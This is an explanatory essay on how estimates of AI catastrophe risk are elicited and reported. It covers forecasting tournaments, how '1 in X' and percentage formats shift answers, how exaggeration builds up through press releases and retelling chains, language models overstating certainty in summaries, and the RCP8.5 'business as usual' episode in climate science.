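AI as Normal Technology acknowledges that uniqueness is a matter of degree. It borrows an example from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who helped to organise the tournament. By 2015 no country had left the euro, but a forecaster could group a Greek exit with failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements or forced changes of currency. Each class gives a different rate, so the forecaster has to choose between them. No class of past events resembles human extinction caused by AI even as closely as these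 resemble a Greek exit, and no record can build up later, because extinction can happen only once.

As *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) explains, Gigerenzer concluded from cases like this that the rules of probability apply only to repeatable events, so people who break them when judging a unique event haven't made a mistake. The paper tested part of this argument by asking participants about ordinary weather, which is repeatable. They often rated two conditions together, such as wind and cloud, as more probable than one of them alone, so the errors don't come from asking about unique events. The experiment can't show whether the rules also apply to unique events, but anyone who rejects them there has to accept odd results, such as an AI takeover that kills everyone being more probable than an AI takeover of any kind.

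If the rules do apply, a forecaster can describe a belief about a unique event by imagining 100 futures. For example, superintelligence exists in 50 of them, and 10 of those 50 end in catastrophe. This wording keeps the condition (superintelligence) visible, along with the 90 futures without a catastrophe, which headlines usually leave out. If natural frequencies help because they make groups visible, this wording should also make people less likely to drop the condition. Nobody seems to have tested this on AI estimates, though it would be an easy experiment.

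The imaginary futures can also mislead readers. A doctor who talks about 103 women with positive tests could find their medical records, but the forecaster only imagines her 100 futures. If she changes her mind, catastrophe may occur in 30 of them instead of 10, even though nothing in the world has changed. A reader who knows natural frequencies from medicine may assume that someone ran 100 simulations. Starting the sentence with "She thinks that" helps to prevent this mistake.

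Even experts find some imaginary groups hard to picture. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) reports that researchers asked doctors to picture 100 patients who had cancer of the oesophagus and certain other characteristics. Although the doctors had seen some such patients, the disease is rare in the Netherlands, where they worked, and they found the task demanding or even impossible.

### "1 in 20" and "5 percent"

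Stating a risk as a frequency also changes how large it feels. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a 5 percent chance as less risky than the same chance written as 1 in 20 people. A newspaper that changes "5 percent" to "1 in 20" therefore makes an estimate more alarming but no less accurate.

Researchers disagree about which way of writing a frequency makes a risk seem largest. According to the same paper, people see a risk as smaller when it is written as 1 in 20 than when it has a larger first number, such as 5 in 100, perhaps because they picture one victim instead of five. But in 2011 Stefania Pighin and colleagues found that people judged a medical risk to be higher when it was written as "1 in X" than when the same risk had a larger first number. Miroslav Sirota and colleagues repeated the test in 2014 and found the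 same effect, but smaller. So "1 in X" wording probably raises the perceived risk compared with a percentage, but its effect compared with other frequencies may depend on the example.

The "1 in X" format causes a different problem when people compare two risks. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters. These are about 1 in 33 and 1 in 263, so the smaller risk has the bigger number. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* advises against comparing "1 in X" figures for this reason. With a common denominator, the estimates become 300 in 10,000 and 38 in 10,000, which people are unlikely to put in the wrong order.

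The paper also recommends giving a risk in more than one format, for example as 5 percent and as 5 of every 100 people. It describes frequencies as especially useful below 1 percent, where percentages need decimals. For AI estimates this would mean writing "0.38 percent, or about 4 in 1,000", which adds only a few words and makes it harder to misread 0.38 as 38.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament produced the most carefully collected estimates that journalists quote. It ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, and ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics.

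Participants first gave their estimates in private, then discussed them online, initially in teams from their own group and later in mixed teams. They could revise their estimates until the end. The organisers offered rewards for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments.

The organisers could not pay forecasters in 2100 for being right about extinction, so for the long-range questions they rewarded people for predicting what other participants would answer. This assumes that people who think hard about the same question should reach similar answers, so the best way to predict the others is to look for the truth. AI as Normal Technology questions whether this works for AI catastrophe, where there is little evidence to find. It also points out that forecasters in a future tournament could simply repeat the published medians.

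The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people survived. Unlike AI Impacts' questions, it did not include disempowerment.

| Event | AI experts, median | Superforecasters, median |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes extinction by 2030 | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
| AI causes extinction by 2050 | 1.1% | 0.03% |
| AI causes extinction by 2100 | 3% | 0.38% |
| AI causes the death of over 10% of humanity by 2100 | 12% | 2% |

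The ratio between the two groups' estimates is largest in the near term, at 200 for 2030 and eight for 2100, but the difference in percentage points is largest in the last row, at ten. Ezra Karger, the economist who led the research, discusses both comparisons in a 2024 interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The ratio matters to someone who multiplies the risk by the damage to decide how much to spend, because one group's estimate for 2100 gives a result eight times as large as the other's. The difference in points is more useful to someone who wants to bring the risk below a fixed level, such as 5 percent.

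Estimates also vary enormously within each group, which the medians don't show. Among the 88 superforecasters, the highest estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero estimate.

#### Months of argument

At the start, the AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 was 6 percent and the superforecasters' was 0.5 percent. By the end, the medians had fallen to 3 percent and 0.38 percent. The gap in percentage points halved, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger told 80,000 Hours that either the arguments or that summer's news might have changed the experts' minds, and he did not put much weight on the change. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concluded that neither side had materially changed the other's views.

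Both groups expected AI to advance quickly. The experts' median date for an advanced AI system, defined by a long list of abilities, was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. They disagreed much more about the consequences. The experts gave a 25 percent chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15 percent in at least one year before 2100, and the superforecasters gave a 2 to 3 percent chance.

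The Forecasting Research Institute tried again with 22 people chosen because they disagreed about AI risk. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the sceptical group at 0.12 percent. According to *AI as Normal Technology*, the study traced many of the disagreements to basic differences in worldview that go beyond AI.

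The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of the tournament's short-range questions that had been resolved by mid-2025 and found that experts and superforecasters had done about equally well overall. This removes one simple reason to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38 percent, that they are better forecasters, but it doesn't favor the experts' 3 percent either. Karger had expected the short-range results to be little help in judging the risk of extinction, because participants who disagreed strongly about that risk hardly disagreed about the next few years.

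### From 2 percent to 1 in 30 million

The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates from the general public. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 was 2 percent, between those of the superforecasters and the AI experts. Their median estimate for extinction from any cause was 5 percent. Karger first wondered whether the tournament had taught him anything he couldn't have learned by asking random people on the internet.

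The researchers then asked the same group again in a different way. They first showed people ten events with known probabilities, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), being killed by lightning in a lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming president of the United States (1 in 10 million). People then answered by filling in the X in "1 in X".

| Extinction by 2100 | Answer as a percentage | Answer as "1 in X", after the examples | The first answer divided by the second |
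|---|---|---|---|
| From any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The estimates fell by a factor of almost a million. In a world of 8 billion people, a 2 percent chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance means about 270. A government might reasonably reorganise its whole AI policy to prevent the first risk and do almost nothing about the second.

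The researchers changed both the format and the examples, so it is unclear which mattered more. The format alone could explain a small part of the drop. If "1 in 50" feels more alarming than "2 percent", people expressing the same mild worry will choose a smaller chance in the "1 in 50" format. But that effect is much too weak to explain a factor of 600,000. People may also have taken the second survey as a hint that their first answers were too high.

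Most of the effect probably came from the examples. Karger's team later repeated the survey without the rarest ones, and several people chose the lowest probability still on the list. They seem to have believed that extinction was about as unlikely as anything could be, and to have taken their number from the list. A cleaner experiment would vary the examples and the answer format separately. Some people would see the same rare events written as percentages, such as 0.00001 percent for a newborn becoming president. Others would answer as "1 in X" after seeing only common events, such as a die landing on five.

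#### Which answer is better?

The lower numbers seem more credible because people gave them after receiving more information. In the interview, Karger showed how information can improve an estimate, though in his example it raised the number. He asked the host, Luisa Rodriguez, for the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, much closer to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000.

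Rodriguez could compare stings with lightning because she knew something about both, for instance that many people are allergic to stings. The lightning figure doesn't help people estimate the risk from AI, because it has no bearing on whether AI will become uncontrollable. An estimate of 1 in 30 million also requires extraordinary confidence. Someone who thinks AI has an even chance of surpassing people by 2100 would have to put the chance that it then wipes out humanity at 1 in 15 million, and nobody has evidence that could support this.

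Human history doesn't support the estimate of 1 in 15 million for extinction from all causes either. Our species has survived for roughly 3,000 centuries, which fits a risk of 1 in 15 million per century but fits a risk of 1 in 10,000 almost as well. That record also provides no evidence about dangers that people have only recently created.

The 2 percent estimate has little support either. Most people rarely deal with anything less likely than 1 percent, and Karger thinks they often can't tell 2 percent from 1 in 300,000. The public's answers are unstable even without new examples or a new format. In an earlier American survey, the research group Rethink Priorities found that the most common estimate of AI extinction by 2100 was about 1 percent, but the median was about 15 percent. A journalist could therefore cite a survey to report that the typical member of the public puts the chance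 of AI extinction at 15 percent, 2 percent or 1 in 30 million. Most people probably have no settled estimate in mind.

### Do AI researchers make the same mistake?

In AI Impacts' surveys, AI researchers gave a median of 5 or 10 percent for extinction or severe disempowerment. A critic could argue from this experiment that they too might have answered 1 in millions if the survey had first listed the odds of being struck by lightning or of a newborn becoming president. AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely, for several reasons.

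It argues that someone who really believes in a chance of 0.0001 percent, and feels obliged to give a whole number, would write 0 or 1. It is hard to see how they would get to 5. This sounds convincing, but the experiment itself counts against it. The public's median for extinction from any cause was also 5 percent, and it still fell to 1 in 15 million. (Two medians don't show how far any one person moved, so some of those who first answered 5 percent may have stayed close to it.)

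AI Impacts also points to the researchers who gave much higher numbers. If an answer of 5 percent really means less than 1 percent, it is unclear what an answer of 10 or 50 percent means. It would be strange if all these researchers meant a minuscule chance. It would also be strange if many researchers truly believed the chance was above 10 percent but hardly any believed it was about 5 percent.

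This is a better argument, but it casts more doubt on the median than on the high answers. In 2023, 47 percent of those who answered the general question gave at least 10 percent. Suppose that all of them meant it, and that everyone who gave a lower number really meant one in a million. The median would fall from 5 percent to one in a million, because 53 percent of the group gave lower numbers, but the share giving at least 10 percent would still be 47 percent. Anyone who doubts AI Impacts' results because of the experiment therefore has a reason to quote that share instead of the median.

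AI Impacts also argues that if reminders of rare events reliably lowered people's estimates, people who think about AI risk for long enough should come across such reminders and lower theirs. But the researchers who had thought most about the social effects of very advanced AI gave probabilities that were similar to those of the other researchers or slightly higher. This is some evidence against a large effect, though people who already find the risk alarming are also more likely to spend time thinking about it.

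AI Impacts noted in October 2025 that it knew of only one observation of the effect, and that the new answers might be no more reliable than the old ones. Both points are fair. The follow-up Karger described, which left out the rarest examples, also surveyed the public. In 2024 he said his team had not yet tried the experiment on superforecasters or experts, and no one seems to have published such a test since.

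Experts would probably change their answers less than the public did, because many of them already had an estimate. Superforecasters are also used to small probabilities. But the public's answers fell so far that even a much weaker effect would matter. If the AI experts' 3 percent fell by a factor of only 100, it would become 0.03 percent, less than a tenth of what the superforecasters said.

Researchers can test which ways of asking about rare events produce the most accurate answers by comparing people's guesses about deaths from lightning or falling refrigerators with the true rates. They cannot check guesses about extinction this way. Karger said early results from a few hundred people suggested that some methods were more accurate than others, though he was not sure this would hold up.

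### Estimates from 2026

In its ninth LEAP survey, in May and June 2026, the institute asked about AI causing a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity. Experts gave separate answers for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by then.

| AI catastrophe by | Slow progress, median expert | Rapid progress, median expert | Both, in 10,000 imagined futures |
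|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% | 8 and 100 |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% | 100 and 500 |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% | 200 and 1,000 |

The Forecasting Research Institute summarises this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but the increase for 2030 is more than twelvefold, which the last column shows more clearly than the percentages.

These figures can't show whether experts have become more or less worried since the tournament. The 10 percent estimate applies only if progress is rapid, whereas the AI experts' 12 percent estimate in 2022 had no such condition. LEAP's experts also include economists and policy specialists.

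Superforecasters don't always give the lowest estimates. In the same survey, their median chance that AI causes an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 70 percent, compared with 62 percent for the experts and 35 percent for the public. Yet they had been the least worried of the three groups about extinction in 2022. They may think an AI accident that kills 50 people is far more likely than one that kills everybody, or they may be more willing than others to write down a very small number.

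LEAP would be a convenient place to test this. The panel began with more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public, and the institute plans to keep surveying it until 2028. The institute could give a random half of each group the list of rare events before asking about extinction, then compare the two halves' answers.

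## Health news and the loss of qualifications in retelling

Most people will never read a survey report like LEAP's. They get its numbers from a newspaper, after a press officer, a reporter and a headline writer have each had a chance to drop a condition. It is hard to tell from the article which of them did it. Researchers have been able to find out in health news, where they can often compare a new study's scientific paper, the university's press release and the news story.

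### Exaggeration before the journalist

*The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) compared 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 with the papers behind them and 668 related news stories. The study looked for more direct advice to readers than the paper gave, stronger causal claims than the paper drew from a correlation, and claims about people based on research in animals or cells. It rated causal claims on a seven-level scale, on which "might increase cancer risk" ranks above "is associated with" and below "increases". A causal claim in a release or news story counted as exaggerated if it ranked higher than the paper's claim.

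*The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) repeated the study with 348 press releases from 2014 and 2015.

| Exaggeration | Year of releases | Releases that had it | News stories that had it, if the release did | News stories that had it, if the release did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | 2011 | 40% | 58% | 17% |
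| Advice | 2014–15 | 51% | 49% | 60% |
| Causal claim | 2011 | 33% | 81% | 18% |
| Causal claim | 2014–15 | 27% | 82% | 16% |
| Claim about people | 2011 | 36% | 86% | 10% |
| Claim about people | 2014–15 | 21% | 72% | 9% |

In the 2011 figures, about 70 percent of the news stories with an exaggerated causal claim followed a press release that already contained one, so the release had usually dropped the paper's qualifications before a journalist saw it. Scientists share responsibility with press officers, since they approve most releases before they go out.

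Sumner and colleagues also give the difference for causal claims as an odds ratio of 20. Exaggeration was only four and a half times as common after an exaggerated release (81 percent against 18 percent), but a hurried reader could take the odds ratio to mean that it was 20 times as common.

The link between exaggeration in press releases and exaggeration in news doesn't prove that one caused the other, since some findings may tempt a press officer and a reporter to exaggerate independently. But reporters rely heavily on releases for science news, so copying is the more likely explanation for most of the shared exaggeration.

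The link for advice disappeared in the second study, perhaps because the measure was poor. If a paper linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease and a reporter sensibly warned against eating too much of it, the researchers had to count the warning as exaggerated advice.

Exaggerated press releases did not clearly get more coverage in either British study. In 2011, 57 percent of releases with an exaggerated causal claim led to at least one news story, compared with 50 percent of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But a Dutch study of 129 releases found that exaggerated ones were about 1.5 times as likely to make the news, so the question is still open.

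### A trial of more careful press releases

If press releases shape the news, more careful releases should produce more careful stories. Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Claims of causality in health news*, using 312 releases that nine British press offices sent them shortly before publication. They randomly chose which releases would get suggested changes. One change matched the headline and main claim to the evidence, for example by writing that wine "may increase" cancer risk when a study had found only a correlation. The other added a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. Some releases got both, and a control group got only a trivial edit, such as "drink" for "beverage".

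The press offices could refuse the suggestions, so Adams and colleagues compared the resulting 2,257 news stories both by the release's assigned group and by the release's final content.

| In the news story | Researchers suggested the change / did not | Final release had the wording / did not |
|---|---|---|
| Statement about cause and effect | 15% / 10% | 20% / under 1% |
| Headline that matches the evidence | 56% / 52% | 60% / 32% |
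| Main claim that matches the evidence | 62% / 60% | 67% / 39% |

Only the first comparison is randomised, and only one of its three differences, the one for headlines, was statistically significant. The second comparison looks much more impressive, but offices that write careful releases may also differ in other ways, such as the subjects they cover.

The randomised comparison was weak partly because many press offices had already become more careful. About 17 percent of releases contained a statement about cause and effect without the researchers suggesting it, and only about 40 percent did when they suggested it. If 20 percent of news stories repeat such a statement when the release contains it, this 23-point difference should produce a difference of four or five points in the news, and the trial found five. The two comparisons are therefore consistent, although the randomised result could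 still be due to chance.

Even on the more favourable comparison, four out of five stories left out a caveat that was in the release. Reporters kept cautious wording more often when it was part of the claim itself. For studies that had found only correlations, 64 percent of news stories made a cautious main claim if the release did, compared with 34 percent if it did not. A reporter who copies the phrase "may increase cancer risk" keeps the "may", but can easily cut a caveat that is in a separate sentence.

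Caution in press releases did not detectably reduce news coverage. Releases for which the researchers had suggested a caveat made the news 53 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for the rest. Softer claims made no difference to coverage.

### Passing a message along a chain

People usually retell news stories to others. *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains* (Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier, 2015) studied how people pass on a risk in conversation, using 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain spent 18 minutes reading six articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial agent, and then discussed it with the second person. The second talked to the third, and so on.

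Most of the information disappeared early, with the heaviest losses in the first two retellings. In one chain, the first person mentioned 30 facts, the second repeated 13, and three reached the end, all distorted. After the first two retellings, each fact had about a 20 percent chance of disappearing each time, which removes about half of the remaining facts in three retellings. No type of fact disappeared faster than the others.

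As people retold the message, its tone lasted longer than its facts and became more alarming. Statements about triclosan's dangers were passed on for longer than reassuring ones. People who considered triclosan dangerous tended to drop the reassuring statements, and those who didn't tended to drop the alarming ones. This link was fairly weak, and the researchers measured people's views of triclosan after the conversations, so some may have formed their view from the message they heard. In computer simulations based on the experiment, even a balanced message became alarming in a chain of worried people and reassuring in a chain of unworried ones.

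The subject of a message also seems to affect how it changes in retelling. In *Bad News Has Wings*, Jagiello and Hills (2018) had 154 people pass on written messages about either nuclear energy, which people tend to dread, or food additives. The first person in each chain read articles with equal numbers of positive and negative statements. Overall, 74 percent of the statements people wrote about nuclear energy were negative, compared with 65 percent for food additives. Only the nuclear messages grew clearly more negative along the chain.

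Jagiello and Hills also tried a correction. They split each chain into two branches at the sixth person and reintroduced the original articles on one of them. The sixth person on that branch distorted 20 percent of statements, compared with 61 percent on the other, but the messages about nuclear energy were not detectably less negative. With only seven chains per topic, the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement. Still, it suggests that a correction can make a story more accurate without making it less alarming.

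### Shortening

Retelling usually shortens a text, and a 64-character headline has little room for conditions. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) separated the effect of length from that of retelling. They took 16 abstracts of medical papers, each about 2,000 characters long, and paid people online to shorten them in five steps, to 1,000, 500, 250, 125 and 64 characters. Each person saw only the previous person's summary, and each abstract went through eight of these chains. Other people shortened the original abstracts directly to the same lengths.

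Retelling distorted the paper's conclusion the most. At a given length, the conclusion came through correctly about 25 percentage points less often in the chains than in the direct summaries. Less important details, such as who took part in the study, stayed more accurate.

In one of the abstracts, coffee drinkers were more likely to die during the study, but less likely once the researchers had adjusted for smoking and other differences. As one chain's summaries got shorter, this qualification became harder to follow. The last summary left it out and so contradicted the paper's conclusion, which is a worse error than overstating it.

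A good summary early in the chain helped. People who worked from the best of the previous summaries preserved most kinds of facts at least as well as people who worked from the original, though they did worse on the conclusion. Summaries that kept the paper's key terms also led to less distortion later in the chain than summaries of similar quality that reworded them.

None of these experiments tracked a probability with a condition attached, and the participants were not journalists. The results make it plausible that the condition "if someone builds superintelligence" would be lost within a few retellings, but they can't show how often that happens.

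### Summaries by language models

American newspapers now use AI widely and seldom disclose it, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). Readers therefore often can't tell whether a person or a language model shortened a text.

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for conclusions broader than those in the original, such as a result about the patients in a trial restated as a claim about patients in general. One paper found that a weekly dose of dulaglutide improved blood sugar control over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Meta's LLaMA 3.3 called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them.

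The three worst models broadened conclusions in 26 to 73 percent of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. For medical articles that experts had also summarised for doctors, the odds of a broad conclusion were almost five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Summaries by Anthropic's Claude models, however, did not differ significantly from the originals. All ten models tested are now old.

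*From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026) asked five newer models to rewrite 397 scientific findings as if for *The New York Times*. The rewriting changed how certain the finding sounded in 44 to 75 percent of cases. By the same measure, journalists' own stories about these findings changed the certainty in 24 percent of cases, though the journalists were not given the same task. Three of the five models raised the certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, and the other two raised and lowered it about equally often.

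The largest models tested from three of the companies still changed the certainty in 46 to 70 percent of the news rewrites. Explicit instructions, including one to preserve the level of certainty, reduced the average for the original five models from 64 to 42 percent. The remaining errors raised and lowered certainty about equally often, whereas without the instructions they had more often raised it.

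These percentages are rough because another language model judged which text sounded more certain. Its judgments matched the average human rating more closely than a typical rater's did, but the raters often disagreed with one another.

Rewriting a claim repeatedly can make it sound more certain than rewriting it once. When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased sentences from radiology reports, 20 percent sounded more certain after one round and 40 percent after five. With scientific findings, most of the change came in the first round.

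Some caution may be disappearing from the original papers too. *SciZoom* (2026) found that words such as "may" and "suggest" became 23 percent rarer in the abstracts of machine learning papers after language models came into wide use, while assertive words such as "prove" stayed about as common. This pattern is consistent with researchers using language models to polish their abstracts, but it doesn't prove that they did.

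A summary can also mislead when it keeps the original wording. *Generics in science communication* (2026) found that the public, scientists and language models interpret statements without a quantity differently. For example, "AI researchers fear extinction" could refer to a few researchers or nearly all of them.

*The 42 problem in AI-assisted research* (Spitale and Germani, 2026) proposes that AI tools for summarising research should report how much they left out and whether the reader can recover it. For an AI catastrophe estimate, a link to the original statement would often be enough.

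### AI estimates without a press release

Nobody seems to have measured how often news stories drop the conditions from AI estimates. The nearest evidence comes from *Understanding Fine-grained Distortions in Reports of Scientific Findings* (2024), which compared findings from four fields with reports of them in science news and on Twitter. Reports added certainty and strengthened causal claims more often when the findings came from computer science than when they came from biology, medicine or psychology, though they sensationalised the computer science findings less.

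AI Impacts' surveys resemble the health studies, because the researchers' own write-ups left out disempowerment before reporters did. But many well-known estimates began in an interview or a short post, without a paper or press release. In those cases, the speaker's first wording may matter even more than a press release does in health news, because reporters have nothing else to copy. This is a conjecture that the health studies don't test.

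One reason to doubt this is that a reporter can easily read a short post in full and quote it exactly. But in September 2026, several outlets quoted Hubinger's estimate correctly in the article and changed his claim in the headline. Careful wording in the original post can't prevent that, because headline writers often work from the reporter's text and not from the source.

Researchers could test the conjecture by coding AI estimates the way Sumner and colleagues coded health claims. They would record the event, time window and condition in each original statement, then check which of these appear in the headline and the article. They could also check whether a condition appears in the coverage more often when the speaker puts it in the same sentence as the number, as the trial by Adams and colleagues suggests it might.

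## Climate projections and intelligence reports

Climate researchers, like journalists and press officers, have dropped the conditions attached to projections. Hundreds of research papers presented RCP8.5, a scenario of very high greenhouse gas emissions, as "business as usual". Climate scientists and American intelligence agencies have tried to give words such as "likely" fixed meanings, and psychologists have tested how well readers understand them.

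### How a high-end scenario became "business as usual"

Nobody knows how much carbon dioxide people will emit over the rest of this century, so climate scientists calculate what would happen under several assumed paths. For the 2013 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, they used four paths, including RCP4.5 and RCP8.5. The number measures how far greenhouse gases and other influences would shift the Earth's energy balance by 2100, so a higher number means more warming. The IPCC's best estimate for RCP8.5 was 4.3°C of warming since pre-industrial times by the last two decades of the century (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, *Factcheck*, 2026).

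The 4.3°C estimate is conditional on a demanding set of assumptions. *RCP 8.5* (Riahi, Rao and colleagues, 2011) assumed that the world's population would reach 12 billion by 2100, while incomes and technology improved slowly. Energy demand would almost triple, coal use would grow almost tenfold, and governments would adopt no policies to limit climate change.

*The representative concentration pathways* (van Vuuren, Edmonds and colleagues, 2011) placed RCP8.5 near the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy, so about nine in ten of those scenarios led to less warming. This is a share of the scenarios that researchers happened to publish, not a probability. The designers chose an even number of pathways so that none would be the clear middle one.

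Many people instead treated RCP8.5, the highest of the four scenarios, as the default. It was the only one without climate policy, so it seemed to show what would happen if governments did nothing. Riahi and colleagues had also described it as "a high-emission business as usual scenario". In Hausfather (2019), *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, Riahi said that it was at the higher end of the possible no-policy scenarios and that he wished he had been clearer about what he meant by business as usual.

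People who build climate scenarios use "business as usual" to mean a future without climate policy, but almost everyone else takes it to mean the future we are heading for. This ordinary meaning leaves out the conditions that governments adopt no climate policy and that population, technology and coal use follow the course Riahi and colleagues described.

Dropping the second condition could matter even more than dropping the first. Hausfather cites a survey in which energy experts gave RCP8.5 a 5 percent chance among futures without climate policy. If, for illustration, the chance of having no climate policy were 50 percent, and emissions could get that high only without it, the overall chance would be 2.5 percent. Hausfather also cites a study, co-written by the economist William Nordhaus, that gave a much higher estimate, a 35 percent chance of exceeding RCP8.5 by the end of the century.

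Pielke (2024), in *The Unstoppable Momentum of Outdated Science*, counted almost 17,000 papers that used RCP8.5 by 2020 and more than 45,000 by 2024. Using the scenario is not a mistake in itself, so these totals don't show how many papers misdescribed it.

#### Criticism and defence

In January 2020 Hausfather and the climate researcher Glen Peters published a comment in *Nature*, "Emissions – the 'business as usual' story is misleading". They wanted researchers and journalists to stop presenting the worst case, RCP8.5, as the most likely outcome, and thought about 3°C of warming was more realistic under the policies of the time. Inside Climate News' *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought* covered their criticism but still described RCP8.5 as meant to show a "business as usual" world, though it added "with little or no climate mitigation".

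Pielke and Ritchie (2021), in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, blamed the persistence of the "business as usual" label for RCP8.5 on a failure of science to correct itself. According to Pielke's *Neither Desirable, nor Possible*, two senior scientists, Chris Field and Marcia McNutt, replied that it was "100% accurate" to call RCP8.5 a business-as-usual pathway with no climate policies in place. They were right in the technical sense, since RCP8.5 is one such pathway, but a reader who takes the phrase in its ordinary sense will still be misled.

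Christopher Schwalm, Spencer Glendon and Philip Duffy defended RCP8.5, arguing that total emissions from 2005 to 2020 had closely matched it and that existing policies were consistent with it until mid-century. In *Reply to Hausfather and Peters* (2020), they called the scenario "neither problematic nor misleading". Total emissions did match closely, but 15 years of agreement is weak evidence about 2100 because most of the scenario's assumed growth in coal use comes later. McSweeney and colleagues report that emissions over the past decade have been closer to RCP4.5.

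The best defence of RCP8.5 is that a worst case is worth studying even if it is unlikely. Its strong warming makes the effects of greenhouse gases easier to distinguish from natural variation in a climate model. The same warming could result from lower emissions if the climate turns out to be unusually sensitive. Hausfather accepts both points. They justify running the scenario but not calling it business as usual. In *BAU wow wow*, Gavin Schmidt (2020) was happy to drop the term but thought doing so was "not very substantive".

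The climate scientist Michael Mann worried about how people would use the criticism. In *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading* (2020), he pointed out that a *Wall Street Journal* opinion piece dismissing the need for rapid emission cuts had relied heavily on an earlier article by Hausfather. People who correct an inflated estimate of AI catastrophe run the same risk, but leaving the mistake in place gives opponents a better argument later.

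#### The scenario's retirement

In its 2021 report, the IPCC described the likelihood of such high emissions as low, but it continued to use RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, an advocacy group, attacked the IPCC in *IPCC Report Relies on RCP 8.5* for relying on a scenario the IPCC considered unlikely.

The IPCC assesses scenarios that other researchers write. One group published the set for the next round of climate models in April 2026. In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) concluded that emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 "have become implausible" because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emission trends. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) calculated that the new "High" scenario leads to about 3.3°C of warming by 2100,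 compared with 4.7°C for SSP5-8.5.

On 16 May 2026 President Trump posted that the UN's top climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" The IPCC had made no such admission. RCP8.5 was a conditional projection, and a conditional projection doesn't become wrong because its condition isn't met. If a doctor tells a smoker that he will probably die young unless he quits, and he quits and lives to 90, the doctor was not mistaken. But after years of hearing RCP8.5 described as business as usual, people could easily believe that scientists had made a forecast and got it wrong.

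The same could happen with AI. Suppose a researcher estimates a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if companies build superintelligence by 2035. Governments then ban superintelligence. The estimate may have been reasonable, and may even have helped cause the ban. But if newspapers had reported the 20 percent without the condition, the researcher would seem to have raised a false alarm.

Leaving out an estimate's condition can also make a risk seem to have fallen more than it has. Hausfather estimates that current policies lead to about 1.7°C less warming than SSP5-8.5, but that progress explains only about 0.7°C of the gap. The rest of the gap exists because SSP5-8.5 was never a likely outcome. Similarly, if a newspaper reported a person's 20 percent conditional estimate one year and the same person's 10 percent overall estimate the next, without mentioning the condition, readers would think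 the danger had halved.

#### Scenarios without probabilities

Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues removed the no-policy scenarios from the new set and gave the remaining ones plain names. They did not assign probabilities to the scenarios, because that would require subjective judgments that climate researchers do not widely share. They described even their judgments of plausibility as subjective and conditional. For example, all seven scenarios leave out the economic damage climate change would cause.

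Climate researchers have far more data than anyone estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe, so their reluctance to assign probabilities is an argument against publishing a p(doom). But when experts give no probability, readers may supply their own, as they did with RCP8.5. The new set of scenarios could have a similar problem. Its "Medium" scenario extends 2025 policies into the future, and although the designers warn that it is not the most likely one, its name suggests that it is.

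Climate researchers could also settle part of their argument by comparing RCP8.5 with what later happened, because it has published figures for population, coal and emissions, and all the modelling groups used the same version. The condition "if superintelligence is built" has no agreed definition and no yearly figures to check. The closest equivalent for AI is the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, which describes slow and rapid progress to every participant before asking about the risk. A headline writer could easily report only the higher estimate, for rapid progress, and leave out the scenario.

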